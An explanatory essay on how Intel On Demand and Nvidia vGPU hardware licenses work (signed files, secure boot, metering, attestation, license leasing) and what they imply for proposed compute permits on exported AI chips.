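# Intel On Demand, Nvidia vGPU licensing and the case for licensed AI compute

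## What a hardware license is and what to ask of one

A processor can ship with working circuits that stay switched off until its maker signs a small file, called a feature license, that permits their use. The buyer already owns the circuits. A feature license can also be a permission borrowed for a limited time, as long as it unlocks a function in hardware the buyer already has.

Intel and Nvidia have both built businesses on hardware licensing. Intel On Demand, at first called Software Defined Silicon, licensed features of Intel's Xeon server processors. Intel described it as a "post manufacturing mechanism for activating additional silicon features", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Intel Preps Software Defined Xeon CPUs*. Most of these features were accelerators, circuits that each do one job, such as compressing data or moving it around in memory. Customers could pay once or by use. According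 to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, which relied on the news site Phoronix, Intel archived the public code repository in November 2025 and took most of the documents off its website. These changes suggest that Intel has abandoned the program.

Nvidia's version applies to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that now do most AI computation. Its virtual GPU (vGPU) software divides one physical GPU among several users, and a user's share slows down unless it obtains a license over the network. Nvidia was still maintaining its vGPU licensing guide in 2026.

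These commercial arrangements interest people who work on AI policy because export controls stop at the point of sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to buy 2,400 AI chips through a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a data center there so that inspectors would find nothing amiss, then sent them on to China. No widely deployed technology could have stopped their use after that. A chip would be worth much less to a smuggler if it needed a compute permit, a digital license without which it would do little or no computation. Under one proposal, offline licensing, the chip would halt when its current signed allowance ran out, with no network connection needed.

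*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) correctly names Intel On Demand as an example of a licensing system already deployed for commercial purposes. But Intel withheld only a few accelerators, and customers could use the rest of the processor without a license. A chip that required a compute permit would block nearly all of its functions without one, and the person trying to use it might have stolen it. How useful the precedent is depends on the licensing mechanism, most of which comes from ordinary cryptography.

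### A signed file and how to cheat with it

Suppose a vendor sells feature X to the owner of processor 123. The vendor writes a file containing one line, "processor 123 may use feature X". Anyone could type that line, so the vendor adds a digital signature.

Signing needs a pair of keys, which are very large numbers that a computer generates together. The vendor keeps the private key secret (when it signs licenses, this is the signing key) and can hand the public key to anybody. Two operations then do the work:

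- sign(file, private key) → signature
- verify(file, signature, public key) → yes or no

The signer first reduces the file to a hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length that changes if any character of the file changes, and then signs the hash. Deriving the private key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computation, so the vendor can safely put the public key into every processor it sells. According to *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards agency NIST, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that a recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who made it. An auditor could therefore confirm that a particular license came from the vendor.

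If the customer copies the file to processor 456, the signature still verifies because the file hasn't changed. But the processor also compares the number in the file with its own, and leaves feature X off because they differ. If the customer changes 123 to 456 in the file, the numbers match but the signature no longer verifies. The lock needs both checks, and the processor needs an identity that its owner cannot rewrite.

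A subtler trick is to present the same file to processor 123 again. This gains nothing if the license is permanent, but if it was for a hundred hours of use, the file passes both checks again and the customer gets another hundred hours for free. To prevent this, the chip has to remember which licenses it has used. O'Gara and colleagues describe one remedy, in which the issuer gives each license a higher number than the last and the chip rejects numbers lower than the latest one it has used.

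None of this hides the file's contents, and a license could be posted on a public web page without harm. The security depends on the keys. A thief with the signing key could issue licenses for every chip that accepts its signatures. An owner who could replace the public key inside one chip with his own could sign any license he liked for that chip.

Vendors also tend to avoid using their most valuable key every day, and certificates help with this. A certificate is a signed file that establishes trust in another public key. The chip trusts public key A from the factory. Once it receives a certificate that contains public key B and is signed with the private key that matches A, it also accepts licenses signed with the private key that matches B. Intel's Authentication Key Certificate has a similar role, supplying the key that authenticates later activation files. Confusingly, Intel also uses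 the word "certificate" for two records that come out of the processor. The state certificate reports the processor's current configuration, and the meter certificate reports how much its features have run.

### Firmware, memory and fuses

On a chip, firmware usually performs the license checks. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs it beneath the operating system. It is the obvious target for a cheat, because an owner who could load a version changed only so that every license check passes would not need to forge anything.

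Secure boot is the standard defense. When the device powers on, it runs a small piece of the manufacturer's code that the owner cannot change. That code verifies the firmware's signature before starting it, and the firmware can do the same for whatever loads next. If a signature fails, the device does not start. O'Gara and colleagues treat chip licensing as a close relative of secure boot, which already imposes an extreme penalty for lacking the right signature. Secure boot alone still accepts old firmware, because that carries a genuine signature too. If the vendor fixes a flaw in its license check, an owner may try to reinstall the flawed version. Rollback protection prevents this with a one-way counter that stops the chip from loading anything older than a set version.

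The counter, the public key, the device's number and the licenses must all survive a power cut, so they need non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. Most non-volatile memory is rewritable. This makes it easy to add a license, but an attacker may also try to restore an earlier copy of the contents, including allowance that has since been spent. One-time fuses are stricter, because these tiny elements in the silicon can be switched only once. They suit a device number, the hash of a public key, or a counter that must only go up.

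Intel's documentation (2022) calls the codes for its licensable features "fuse bundles", but it places the installed licenses in a region of non-volatile memory. The name alone is not a reason to think that each activation burns a physical fuse.

### Virtual machines and drivers

Nvidia's system instead licenses virtual GPUs. A virtual GPU is the share of a physical Nvidia GPU that one virtual machine receives. A virtual machine is a computer made of software. One physical server can run dozens of them, each with its own operating system and users, while a program called a hypervisor divides the server's processor and memory among them.

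A driver is the software an operating system uses to work with a piece of hardware. Nvidia supplies the driver inside the virtual machine, and the countdown to Nvidia's penalties begins once the machine has started and loaded it. Nvidia says the enforcement works "through software", and the customer administers the machine on which that software runs. The enforcement is therefore in a different position from firmware that the chip verifies before the firmware starts, though this does not make it easy to defeat.

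### Three things called a license

So far "license" has meant a digital file or lease that a machine checks, but it can also mean a contract, usually an end-user license agreement (EULA), that a court enforces. Nvidia's terms for vGPU products (2024), for example, grant the customer a limited, non-transferable right to use the software in return for fees. Customers who offer the software as a service must report on request, up to once a month, how many users they have enabled and for which dates, so that Nvidia can work out what they owe.

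Nvidia enforces some vGPU licenses through software and others only through its end-user license agreement (EULA). If a virtual machine has a whole physical GPU to itself and runs professional 3D graphics, software enforces the license. If it runs ordinary PC applications instead, only the EULA does, and Nvidia's status command reports the product as licensed even though no server has issued a license. NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* also describes a class of virtual GPU that requires a license for every simultaneous user, but software enforces this for only one of them and the EULA covers the rest. A count of vGPU customers would therefore overstate how many of them a technical lock restricts.

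The third sense of "license" is the export license, which University of Washington's *Export License* defines as a government agency's written permission to send certain goods, in a stated quantity or value, to a stated destination. It can also cover giving them to a foreign national, even one already in the United States. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides on applications for dual-use goods such as AI chips, and its *Part 750* sets out how it issues, suspends and revokes licenses. Revoking a license has no effect on a chip already running abroad.

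The license a chip reads is technically unrelated to an export license, as O'Gara and colleagues state. A smuggled chip could hold a valid digital license, and a lawfully exported one could sit idle because its digital license had expired. Policy could still link the two. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department define security and governance features and exempt exported hardware that has them from new restrictions. In October 2023, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked for proposals for technical solutions that might earn an exemption. Under such rules, a chip's built-in lock would count in favor of allowing its export.

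### Questions for any licensing system

On Demand, vGPU and the proposed permits differ on almost every point that matters for control, so it helps to ask the same questions about each.

1. Who signs? Whoever holds the signing key decides which machines work, and that may not be the company the customer deals with. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* sends owners of Lenovo servers to a Lenovo website for the file that activates an Intel feature. A website can hand out signed files without holding the private key.

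2. Which machine or user does the license name? Intel's activation keys each name one processor, by its Protected Processor Inventory Number, so a replacement processor needs a new key. Nvidia's licenses float: a virtual machine borrows one from a pool and gives it back. Tying a license to a single chip makes copies useless, at the price of more paperwork whenever hardware fails.

3. What does the hardware withhold without it? An unlicensed On Demand processor keeps its basic capabilities. Nvidia goes a good deal further. In release 16 of its software, a virtual GPU that has gone 24 hours without a license can no longer run CUDA, the interface through which most AI programs use an Nvidia chip. On this one point vGPU is nearer to a compute permit than On Demand was, although On Demand is the example researchers cite.

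4. Where does the check run? It may run in the chip's firmware, in a driver, on a server somewhere else, or nowhere at all if only a contract applies. The answer largely determines what a cheat has to alter.

5. How does the issuer measure use? Intel's meter counts time, by default in steps of one second. A permit for AI work might instead count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy or clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work). The choice matters, since a chip that idles for an hour and one that trains a model for an hour look the same to a wall clock.

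6. How does permission end? A permanent license never runs out, a lease lapses if nobody renews it, and a metered allowance gets used up. Cancelling early is harder. A chip with no network connection cannot learn that its issuer has changed its mind, so the issuer has to wait for the current allowance to finish, and the size of each allowance sets the length of that wait. The issuer may also be the one to leave, as Intel seems to have done.

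7. Whom does the lock have to stop? O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues. At the bottom are attackers who spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. Above them come attackers who will spend substantial sums but still hope not to be caught, and at the top are those who will spend very heavily and do not care who knows.

Most buyers of a commercial feature license probably belong at the bottom of that scale, because they have a contract to lose, they will need the vendor again, and the feature costs less than a serious attempt to break the lock. A government with a warehouse of smuggled AI chips belongs at the top, and it can take apart as many of them as it likes. According to CNAS, designers of commercial mechanisms do not typically plan for a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Even a good record among paying customers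 is therefore weak evidence that a lock would hold against such a government.

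## Activating and metering a feature on an Intel Xeon

Intel offered On Demand on certain models of its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors. Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024), a manual for owners of Lenovo servers, describes five features that those processors could ship with switched off:

- QuickAssist Technology (QAT) encrypts, decrypts and compresses data, which leaves the processor's general-purpose cores free for other work.
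- Dynamic Load Balancer (DLB) manages queues in hardware, passing work from the software that produces it to the software that consumes it.
- Data Streaming Accelerator (DSA) copies and transforms data on its way between the processor, memory, storage and network devices.
- In-Memory Analytics Accelerator (IAA) speeds up database queries and shrinks the memory that a database needs.
- Software Guard Extensions (SGX) encrypts private regions of memory called enclaves, which protect a program's code and data even from software that runs with higher privileges. Lenovo labels this upgrade "512 GB", presumably the amount of memory that enclaves can use.

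In the 5th generation, Intel added Virtual RAID on CPU, which combines several drives into one array. Intel offered one version, limited to keeping identical copies of the data on separate drives, only through On Demand. QuickAssist was older, and according to Fischer, in *Intel On Demand*, Intel had previously included it only in particular processors, so customers had to choose the right processor at the start. With On Demand, they could decide later.

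Lenovo sold the features in bundles. Its Analytics Suite 4 contains the IAA and DSA accelerators, while Analytics Suite 1 contains only IAA. The number in each name is probably the number of copies of each accelerator, because a sample report in Lenovo's online instructions shows a processor with four "instances" of DSA and four of IAA. If so, a license could set which functions the buyer received and how much of each.

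Under what Intel called the activation model, customers made a one-time purchase, either with the server or later as an upgrade. Under the consumption model, they paid by use through a company that supplied the hardware as a service. Intel lists Supermicro, Montage Technology and Variscale as activation providers, HPE and phoenixNAP as consumption providers, and Lenovo as both.

Intel's product page gives no prices and refers customers of the consumption model to the providers or an Intel representative. Without a price, it is hard to say how much a customer stood to gain by breaking the hardware lock, which makes On Demand harder to use as a test of such locks.

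### Two files and a cold reboot

Each processor in a server has its own On Demand interface. Software reaches it through a mailbox, a 1,024-byte buffer it shares with the processor's firmware. The software writes a message there, with a command number at the end, and sets a flag. The firmware carries out the command, clears the flag and leaves a code for success, failure or timeout. Intel documents commands for installing keys and licenses and for reading records back, but none for removing a license.

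An activation takes four steps:

1. Software writes the Authentication Key Certificate (AKC), which the processor needs for checking licenses, into the processor's non-volatile memory.
2. Software writes the Capability Activation Payload (CAP), the signed license for a particular feature. The processor authenticates it using the AKC. If that succeeds, the processor updates its own configuration.
3. The owner switches the machine off completely and on again, which is a cold reboot. The feature does not fully work until then.
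4. Software reads the state certificate, which lists the licenses now on the processor.

Intel publishes the layout in which the processor stores a license. The license contains, in order, its type ("one time upgrade" or "metered upgrade"), a 64-bit license ID, the Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN) of the processor it is for, a revision number, and the number of features it unlocks. Each feature has a four-character code followed by 28 spare bytes. The firmware ignores the spare bytes, but the signature covers them, so changing them would invalidate the license.

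The same region of memory holds a 384-bit hash of what Intel calls "the OEM's" key. OEM stands for original equipment manufacturer, which in this trade usually means the company that builds the server. The key belongs to ECDSA, a common signature algorithm based on elliptic curves, and Intel's description suggests that the public key itself arrives together with the license. In that case the processor would need to make three comparisons:

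- hash(public key supplied with the license) = hash stored from the AKC?
- verify(license, signature, that public key) = yes?
- PPIN in the license = the processor's own PPIN?

Storing a hash instead of the whole key saves memory without weakening security, since finding a second key with the same hash is impractical. This sequence is a reconstruction from the data that Intel lists. Intel has not published the firmware that performs the checks.

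The processor must also authenticate the AKC, or an owner could install his own public key in its place. It counts failed attempts to install an AKC, which implies that it does check the certificate. Intel does not specify in its interface documents what the processor checks it against, but the obvious candidate is a public key that Intel built into the processor at the factory.

The processor counts failed AKCs and failed CAPs separately, with a threshold for each, and a power cycle resets both counts. Each count and threshold is three bits long, so none can exceed seven. The limits may be there to slow down someone feeding the firmware malformed files in search of a bug, or to protect the memory, which tolerates a limited number of updates. The processor sets warning flags when it has used 50, 75 and 90 percent of those updates. The limits can't be there to stop people guessing signatures,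 because guessing an ECDSA signature of this size is infeasible at any speed.

### The Linux driver

Intel wrote a driver so that administrators could perform these steps from Linux. Box (2022) submitted it in February 2022 in *[PATCH 0/3] Intel Software Defined Silicon*. The patch lists Linux 5.17 as the expected version, but the Linux kernel (2022) documentation dates the interface to version 5.18. Linux presents the driver as a folder of files for each processor, and reading or writing a file sends the matching mailbox command.

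| File | What it does | Linux version |
|---|---|---|
| `provision_akc` | Writes an AKC to the processor | 5.18 |
| `provision_cap` | Writes a CAP to the processor | 5.18 |
| `state_certificate` | Reads the record of installed licenses | 5.18 |
| `registers` | Reads the PPIN, failure counts and other status information | 5.18 |
| `meter_certificate` | Reads the record of use | 6.2 |
| `meter_current` | Reads a fresher snapshot of use, without attestation | Added to the driver in April 2024 |

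Only the root user, the account with full control of a Linux system, can access the files for installing licenses and reading records. A license file can be at most 1,016 bytes long because the command takes up the last eight bytes of the mailbox. Intel (2022) also supplied a command-line tool that translates the records into readable text, so the administrator doesn't have to handle the files directly.

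The driver passes the AKC or CAP to the processor without checking its signature, and the processor authenticates it. This is a strength of the design because the driver's source code is public and an owner with root access can rewrite it, but a rewritten driver still has to deliver a validly signed license. To defeat the lock, the owner would have to attack the processor's firmware or memory, or obtain a key.

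According to the Linux driver's change log, the server's startup firmware, the BIOS, sets the bit that enables provisioning, and the driver hides the installation files when the bit is off. Since April 2024 the driver has also enforced a lock that the BIOS can set, which lets software on the operating system read the records but not install a key or license. A component that Intel calls the out-of-band agent can also use the mailbox. On a server this is normally the management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage the machine even when its operating system is down. A server maker could therefore leave installation entirely to the controller.

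To stop one program from holding the mailbox indefinitely, Intel's firmware now delays repeated requests by up to 2.1 seconds, and the driver keeps trying for up to 2.5 seconds. This delay is trivial for an upgrade that a customer buys once.

### An activation on a Lenovo server

Suppose a company owns a Lenovo server with two Xeons that support On Demand, and wants to add Analytics Suite 4. If it had ordered the suite with the server, Lenovo or one of its partners would have installed the license during configuration and testing, and the company would never have seen a key. To add the suite later, the company orders it by part number, like any other option. Lenovo requires every processor in a machine to have identical On Demand features, so it needs a license for each.

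The company first receives an email with an authorization code, which is proof of purchase but does not unlock anything or identify a processor. An administrator then reads the PPIN of each processor through the server's management controller or with Lenovo's command-line tool. On Lenovo's Features on Demand website, the administrator enters the authorization code, the machine type and serial number, and one processor's PPIN. The website generates an activation key for that processor, and the administrator downloads it.

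Lenovo was already selling hardware licenses through this website before it added Intel's features, which probably made them cheap to offer. The website's manual mentions that Lenovo stopped sending authorization codes by post in January 2017, and its worked examples are upgrades for a management controller and a network adapter.

The website does little to verify that the hardware exists. According to Lenovo's general instructions for requesting keys, the site may warn that the serial number or the device's identifier is not in Lenovo's system, but the administrator can check for typing errors and continue. This is safe for a business selling upgrades, because a customer who enters a false PPIN has paid for a key that won't work on any chip. An authority issuing compute permits would have a harder time, because it would want to know where a chip was and who was using it, and a PPIN doesn't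 reveal either.

The administrator installs the key through the management controller's web page, through an interface for automated requests, or with the command-line tool. In a large data center, the last two avoid the need to upload thousands of files by hand. A company with more than one key must install them in the order it acquired them. Lenovo does not explain this rule. Each license has a revision number, so the order would matter if the processor rejected a lower revision after a higher one, but Intel does not document such a check.

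The administrator then power cycles the server. The new license may be pending until then; the report that Lenovo's tools export has a field for the number of pending CAPs. Once the server is back on, the administrator can list the installed features to confirm that the new ones are included.

He can also export a state report and upload it to Lenovo. The report contains the PPIN, the number of pending licenses and the state certificate, and Lenovo uses it to update its information about the processor. Lenovo marks this step as optional, so the feature works even if he never uploads the report. With a one-time purchase, the seller already has its money and so has little reason to require the report.

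When a processor fails, the company can move its features to a replacement. The administrator reads the old processor's PPIN before removing it, enters both processors' PPINs on the website, selects the features to move, and downloads a new activation key. He installs the key as before, with another power cycle. Intel designed the license format to allow such transfers. It says the license ID is for tracking a license that may "migrate from one CPU to another". Its command-line tool also prints a "Previous PPIN" for each license, which it reads from a field that the published layout marks only as reserved.

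Lenovo's customers thus handle one file, the activation key, while Intel's interface has two, the AKC and the CAP. The factory may install the AKC in advance; the memory region's layout allows for a processor with a license key but no licenses. Alternatively, the activation key may contain both files, with Lenovo's controller writing one after the other. Lenovo's instructions are compatible with either explanation.

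### When the key doesn't work

Lenovo's *Troubleshooting & FAQs* lists the error messages for failed installations, several of which correspond to ways of cheating. For example, "Invalid processor PPIN in Activation key" appears when someone tries to use a key on a processor other than the one specified in the key.

Another message reads "was installed in the processor already". Every license has a 64-bit ID, so the processor can easily recognize a duplicate. With a permanent license, this message mainly helps an administrator who has picked the wrong file. If a license covered a fixed number of hours, the same check would stop the owner from reusing it.

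No message in the list refers to a bad signature. A forged key might produce the message "The activation key format is invalid" or an unexplained internal error. The processor itself, however, has a status bit that records a failed authentication during provisioning.

These messages come from Lenovo's management tools, which may perform some of the checks themselves. The tools could recognize a badly formatted file without involving the processor, for example. Lenovo's list is therefore good evidence of what the system checks, but weaker evidence of which component does the checking. The PPIN check can only protect Intel's sales if the processor makes it too, because an administrator with root access on Linux can often bypass Lenovo's controller and write a license directly to the mailbox.

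Two more messages show that the design is poorly suited to a permit that somebody must keep renewing. One appears when the processor's memory does not have enough space, and Lenovo's only advice is to contact support. Intel says the number of licenses in that memory always goes up, and its tool sets a maximum of 16 per processor. A processor that needed a new license every week would reach that limit in less than four months. The other message appears when the processor needs a cold reset before the next installation, because it accepts only a few installations between power cycles.

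Even a single renewal would be disruptive if it worked like an On Demand activation, since the license takes full effect only after a power cycle. An operator can schedule one for an upgrade without much trouble, but having to power cycle a cluster of AI chips mid-training every time their permits expire would be a serious problem. A designer could avoid this by storing the current allowance in a single slot that each renewal overwrites, and by letting the chip accept renewals while running. That would require new engineering, and On Demand is not evidence that it would work.

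A determined owner might leave the license files alone and attack the memory that stores them. Intel's status register has one error bit for the installed licenses and another for the metering data, and Intel's tool prints both under a heading about authorization errors in the contents of non-volatile memory. This suggests that the firmware authenticates the stored data and could detect a crude alteration. The published documents do not cover an attack that restores an old but genuine copy of the memory.

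### The meter

Under the consumption model somebody has to find out how much a customer has used. For this the processor keeps a meter certificate. Intel gives its contents as follows:

- the letters MTDB and a version number, which identify the type of record
- the processor's PPIN
- the length of one counter unit in milliseconds, 1,000 by default
- a master reference counter, which counts the units of time for which the processor has had power and only ever goes up
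- for each metered feature, its four-character code and a counter

The first field, which Intel calls a "signature", is only a label. The layout contains no cryptographic signature, so anyone who has read the record out of the processor can edit it. Proof that the record is genuine has to come from attestation, a signed statement by the processor about its own contents.

An invented example shows how a provider could bill from two readings taken 30 days apart:

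| | First reading | Second reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master reference counter | 5,000,000 | 7,592,000 | 2,592,000 seconds (30 days) |
| Feature counter | 1,200,000 | 1,560,000 | 360,000 seconds (100 hours) |

The provider charges for 100 hours. The reference counter shows that the processor had power for the whole month, so there is no unexplained gap. If that counter had risen by only ten days, the server might have been off for the other twenty, or the customer might have sent an old record. Each counter is four bytes long, enough to count seconds for about 136 years, so it never needs to be reset. The provider can therefore lose a reading and still bill correctly from the next one.

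Intel's published layout does not define what makes a feature counter advance. Box (2022), in *[PATCH 4/9] platform/x86/intel/sdsi*, describes the meter's contents as "utilization metrics of enabled features". The counter could advance whenever the accelerator is enabled, or only while it is doing work. The difference would greatly affect a bill, and would matter even more to a regulator trying to work out how much computation a chip had done. In either case, the meter does not record how many bytes an accelerator compressed or how many queries it ran.

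The record is also a little out of date. According to the Linux kernel change log, the version of the meter that supports attestation updates only every eight hours, so it may be missing up to eight hours of recent use. In April 2024 Intel added the `meter_current` file to show administrators the latest values, but a reader has to take those on trust, and Intel's tool labels them "live unattested meter data". A newer version of the mailbox has a field named "Metering update period", which suggests that the interval might be adjustable, though Intel doesn't say who may set it.

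On Linux, only the root user can read the meter file, which appears only on processors with metering enabled. The management controller may also be able to read the meter, since it has its own access to the mailbox. Intel's interface has no command for the processor to send its record to Intel or anyone else, so a person or program has to fetch the record and pass it on. A provider that runs the server can do this itself. If only the customer has root access, the provider depends on the customer to hand over the reading.

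### Billing for use or limiting it

Nothing in the interface suggests that the processor ever stopped a feature because the customer had used too much of it. A metered license differs from a permanent one in its type number, and the published format contains no maximum number of hours or expiry date. The meter certificate contains counters but no limits to compare them with, and no mailbox command adds credit. Lenovo's sample report lists the expiry date for the On Demand features as "N/A", but does not identify the license type. The consumption model appears to have been postpaid, with the processor counting usage and the provider sending a bill.

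Unpublished firmware may have done more. Intel left much of the format reserved, and some of those fields may have a purpose it hasn't announced. But it would have been odd for Intel to sell a feature with a limit that nobody could see or top up through the documented interface.

On Demand had both a usage counter and signed licenses on the processor, but the public documents show no link between the two. This is the biggest difference between On Demand and the proposal for AI chips, because offline licensing depends on the chip comparing its use with a signed allowance. Adding that comparison would take very little logic. The hard part would be dealing with the consequences of errors and tampering. If a billing meter occasionally undercounts, the vendor loses some revenue and can correct the error on the next invoice. When the counter decides whether a chip runs, every error either stops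 legitimate work or lets forbidden work continue, and the chip's owner has a much stronger reason to tamper with the counter.

### Proving that a record is genuine

On processors that support it, a verifier can check the state and meter certificates through an exchange called SPDM, short for Security Protocol and Data Model. SPDM is an industry standard by which one component asks another to prove its identity and condition. In Intel's version the component that asks is the platform root of trust, the part of the server responsible for verifying the others. The On Demand hardware answers. The exchange goes as follows:

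1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and on algorithms. Intel supports ECDSA signatures and hashes of 384 bits.
2. The root of trust fetches the hardware's certificate, which contains a public key. If it already has a copy, it can ask for a hash to confirm that nothing has changed.
3. The root of trust sends a challenge, which under SPDM contains a nonce, a number used once. The hardware signs its answer with the private key that matches the certificate.
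4. The root of trust requests measurements. The hardware returns a hash of the memory that holds the state certificate and a hash of the memory that holds the meter certificate, and can sign these if asked.
5. The verifier hashes its own copy of the record and compares the result.

If a customer has changed 100 hours to 10, the hashes will differ. The nonce reveals when a customer resubmits last month's record and signature, because the old signature does not cover the new nonce. This would resolve the ambiguity in the billing example, where a low reference counter could mean either that the server had been off or that the record was stale. After every reset, the two sides have to agree on versions and algorithms again.

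Attestation is probably the part of On Demand that would carry over best to AI chips. It lets a verifier confirm, without relying on the operating system, which licenses a particular processor holds and what its meter reads. But the measurements cover only two regions of memory and do not include the programs that the processor ran. A signed record also cannot show that the counter measured the right thing.

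Intel describes an attestation exchange between two components of the same server. A remote provider or government would need the server to relay the messages, which is feasible because relaying a signed answer does not let the server alter it. The standard Linux driver had no file for attestation. In April 2024 its developers reworked the mailbox code to prepare for commands that both send and receive data, as attestation does, but the change log up to December 2024 contains no commit that adds attestation. The ordinary state report for Lenovo doesn't use attestation either. It lists a time stamp, some identifiers, the PPIN and the certificate, and the customer uploads it as a file, which is enough to keep a customer database in order.

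### The missing signer

Intel has documented how a processor receives a license in enough detail for a programmer to write a driver, but it has published much less about how licenses are made. Its interface documents do not cover where the signing keys were kept, who could use them, or what would happen if somebody stole one.

The reference to "the OEM's" key suggests that each server maker had its own key. Intel would sign an AKC for Lenovo's key, and Lenovo could then sign licenses for its customers without asking Intel each time. Lenovo's statement that its website "will generate the Activation Key" is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with the website forwarding the PPIN to Intel and returning whatever Intel signs, or with Intel holding a separate key for each manufacturer.

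These arrangements look identical to the customer but have different risks. If Lenovo held a key, a break-in at Lenovo could expose the features of every processor that accepted that key, while processors in other makers' servers might be unaffected. If Intel held all the keys, attackers would have fewer places to target, but each break-in could expose more processors. A third secret is the private attestation key, which each processor needs to sign its answers. Intel mentions a certificate chain for this key but does not name the issuer. An engineer could therefore use the published record to copy the customer's half of On Demand fairly closely, but would need other sources for the issuer's half, on which a system of compute permits would depend.

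## Leasing a license for an Nvidia virtual GPU

Nvidia has published far more than Intel about how it issues licenses, because its customers do part of the issuing themselves. A company buys vGPU licenses, and a license server lends them to virtual machines at startup and takes them back at shutdown. The company can run that server in its own building.

### Four products, one of them for AI

Nvidia sells four kinds of vGPU license. Each goes with a series of virtual GPUs, which Nvidia labels with a letter:

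- Virtual Applications (vApps), for the A-series, is for streaming single programs or shared desktops to many users.
- Virtual PC (vPC), for the B-series, is for ordinary office desktops with web browsing and video.
- RTX Virtual Workstation (vWS), for the Q-series, is for professional graphics.
- vGPU for Compute, for the C-series, is for AI and other heavy computation.

Customers get the compute license with Nvidia AI Enterprise, a paid bundle of AI software. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Does NVIDIA AI Enterprise include vWS, vPC, or vApps licenses*, a customer asked whether the bundle also covered the other three products. The reply was that it includes only the C-series, because the others would most likely need different GPUs that can handle graphics. The graphics products are still somewhat relevant to AI because programs can also use CUDA on those virtual GPUs.

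NVIDIA's *Licensing*, the page with the current rules for vGPU for Compute, includes a sample status report for a virtual GPU named H100-80C. The H100 is a data-center chip widely used for AI, and "80C" appears to mean a C-series virtual GPU with all 80 gigabytes of the chip's memory. So a virtual machine can have an entire GPU and still need a license if it receives the GPU through Nvidia's virtualization software. A machine needs a license for each C-series virtual GPU, while a graphics workstation needs only one license for all its Q-series virtual GPUs.

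A company that trains a model on its own GPUs, in servers without a hypervisor, needs no vGPU license. It installs Nvidia's ordinary driver and runs CUDA. This setup, called bare metal, is a common way to train large models. In release 20 of the vGPU software, Nvidia lists bare-metal uses that need a license, but they are professional graphics and PC applications, not plain computation. The company would pay for AI Enterprise only if it wanted that software, and the GPU would run at full speed either way.

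The rules are less clear for pass-through, in which the hypervisor assigns a whole physical GPU to one virtual machine. In release 13, Nvidia listed pass-through as a supported deployment for its compute product, and the licensing software still has a setting for a compute license on a physical GPU. But for compute workloads, Nvidia's current licensing pages describe software enforcement only on C-series virtual GPUs.

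The license therefore covers a particular way of using the chip. An H100 needs a license when Nvidia's software presents it to virtual machines as virtual GPUs, but not when its owner runs CUDA on it directly. A compute permit would have to cover both uses. Direct use matters more, since a smuggler's customer would not need virtual machines.

### From a purchase to a token

Suppose a university has bought ten licenses for vGPU for Compute. The Nvidia License System handles the rest. In its quick-start guide for version 4.0.0, Nvidia describes a procedure with five main steps:

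1. The ten licenses appear as an entitlement on the Nvidia Licensing Portal, a website where customers manage what they have bought.
2. An administrator creates a license allocation, which is a named set of licenses from the entitlement. She might put six in an allocation for the physics department and four in another for biology.
3. She deploys each allocation to a service instance, the program that lends licenses to virtual machines.
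4. She generates a client configuration token, a small file that virtual machines need in order to find the service instance.
5. She copies the token to a particular folder on each virtual machine and restarts Nvidia's licensing service there. From then on, the machine obtains licenses without her help.

Nvidia calls the allocation a "license server" in its older documents, which is confusing because the allocation is only an entry on a website. The service instance is the machine that lends the licenses, and there are two kinds.

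A Cloud License Service (CLS) instance runs on Nvidia's portal. Nvidia and its cloud provider maintain it, and the administrator has nothing to download. A Delegated License Service (DLS) instance runs on the customer's premises and is, as Nvidia puts it, "fully disconnected" from the portal, so the administrator has to download the allocation as a file and upload it to the instance by hand. Four virtual processors, 8 gigabytes of memory and 15 gigabytes of disk space are enough for a small DLS installation.

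She must also register the DLS instance with Nvidia. Normally she downloads a token from the instance and uploads it to the portal. If the university's network is air-gapped (not connected to the outside world), she types the instance's ID into the portal instead. Nvidia ties the allocation to that instance. In the air-gapped case she can download the first allocation file only once, so she has to keep it safe until it is installed.

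With a DLS instance, Nvidia approves a number of licenses and the customer's server lends them out one by one. This resembles the use of certificates, although Nvidia does not describe the cryptography in these guides. An allocation file is valid for at most three years, so the delegation is also limited in time. A similar arrangement would let an AI data center keep working without a connection to whoever issued its permits, but the issuer would have to trust a server held by the people it was trying to control. Nvidia calls the DLS "a secure, hardened environment", which may be secure enough for licensing software to paying customers.

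The client configuration token contains an expiry date and the address of the license server, but it is not a license. According to VMware, whose virtualization software many vGPU customers use, it is a JSON Web Token, a common format for passing signed text between computers. Anyone can decode it and read its contents. A token lasts 12 years by default, and the administrator of a DLS instance can create one that never expires. The token's lifetime does not affect how long a machine may keep a borrowed license.

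Many machines can also use the same token. An administrator can put one copy in a shared network folder or include it in the master image from which she creates new virtual machines. The token still works after she updates the image, as long as it has not expired. Nvidia can allow copying more freely than Intel because the service instance still counts the licenses it lends.

### Borrowing and returning

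When a virtual machine starts, Nvidia's software picks the type of license that matches the machine's virtual GPU and sends a request to the service instance over an encrypted connection. If the pool has an available license of that type, the machine borrows it and, by default, keeps the license until it shuts down. In release 20, the administrator can instead have the machine borrow a license when a user logs in and return it when the user logs out. This suits desktops that stay on overnight with nobody using them.

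If the physics department has six licenses and six virtual machines are using them, a seventh machine will not get a license. In a sample log from Nvidia, the error reads "Insufficient count for the requested feature", and the machine tries again about every 100 seconds. It will succeed once another machine returns its license. The customer therefore pays for the number of virtual GPUs in use at once, regardless of how much computation they do.

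Every lease expires. In release 16, it lasted one day by default, and the administrator could set any period from ten minutes to seven days. A machine that stays on has to keep renewing its lease, which it does over the network, without the restart that an Intel license needed. Nvidia's practice is therefore better evidence than Intel's that a GPU can work under short permissions that somebody must keep extending.

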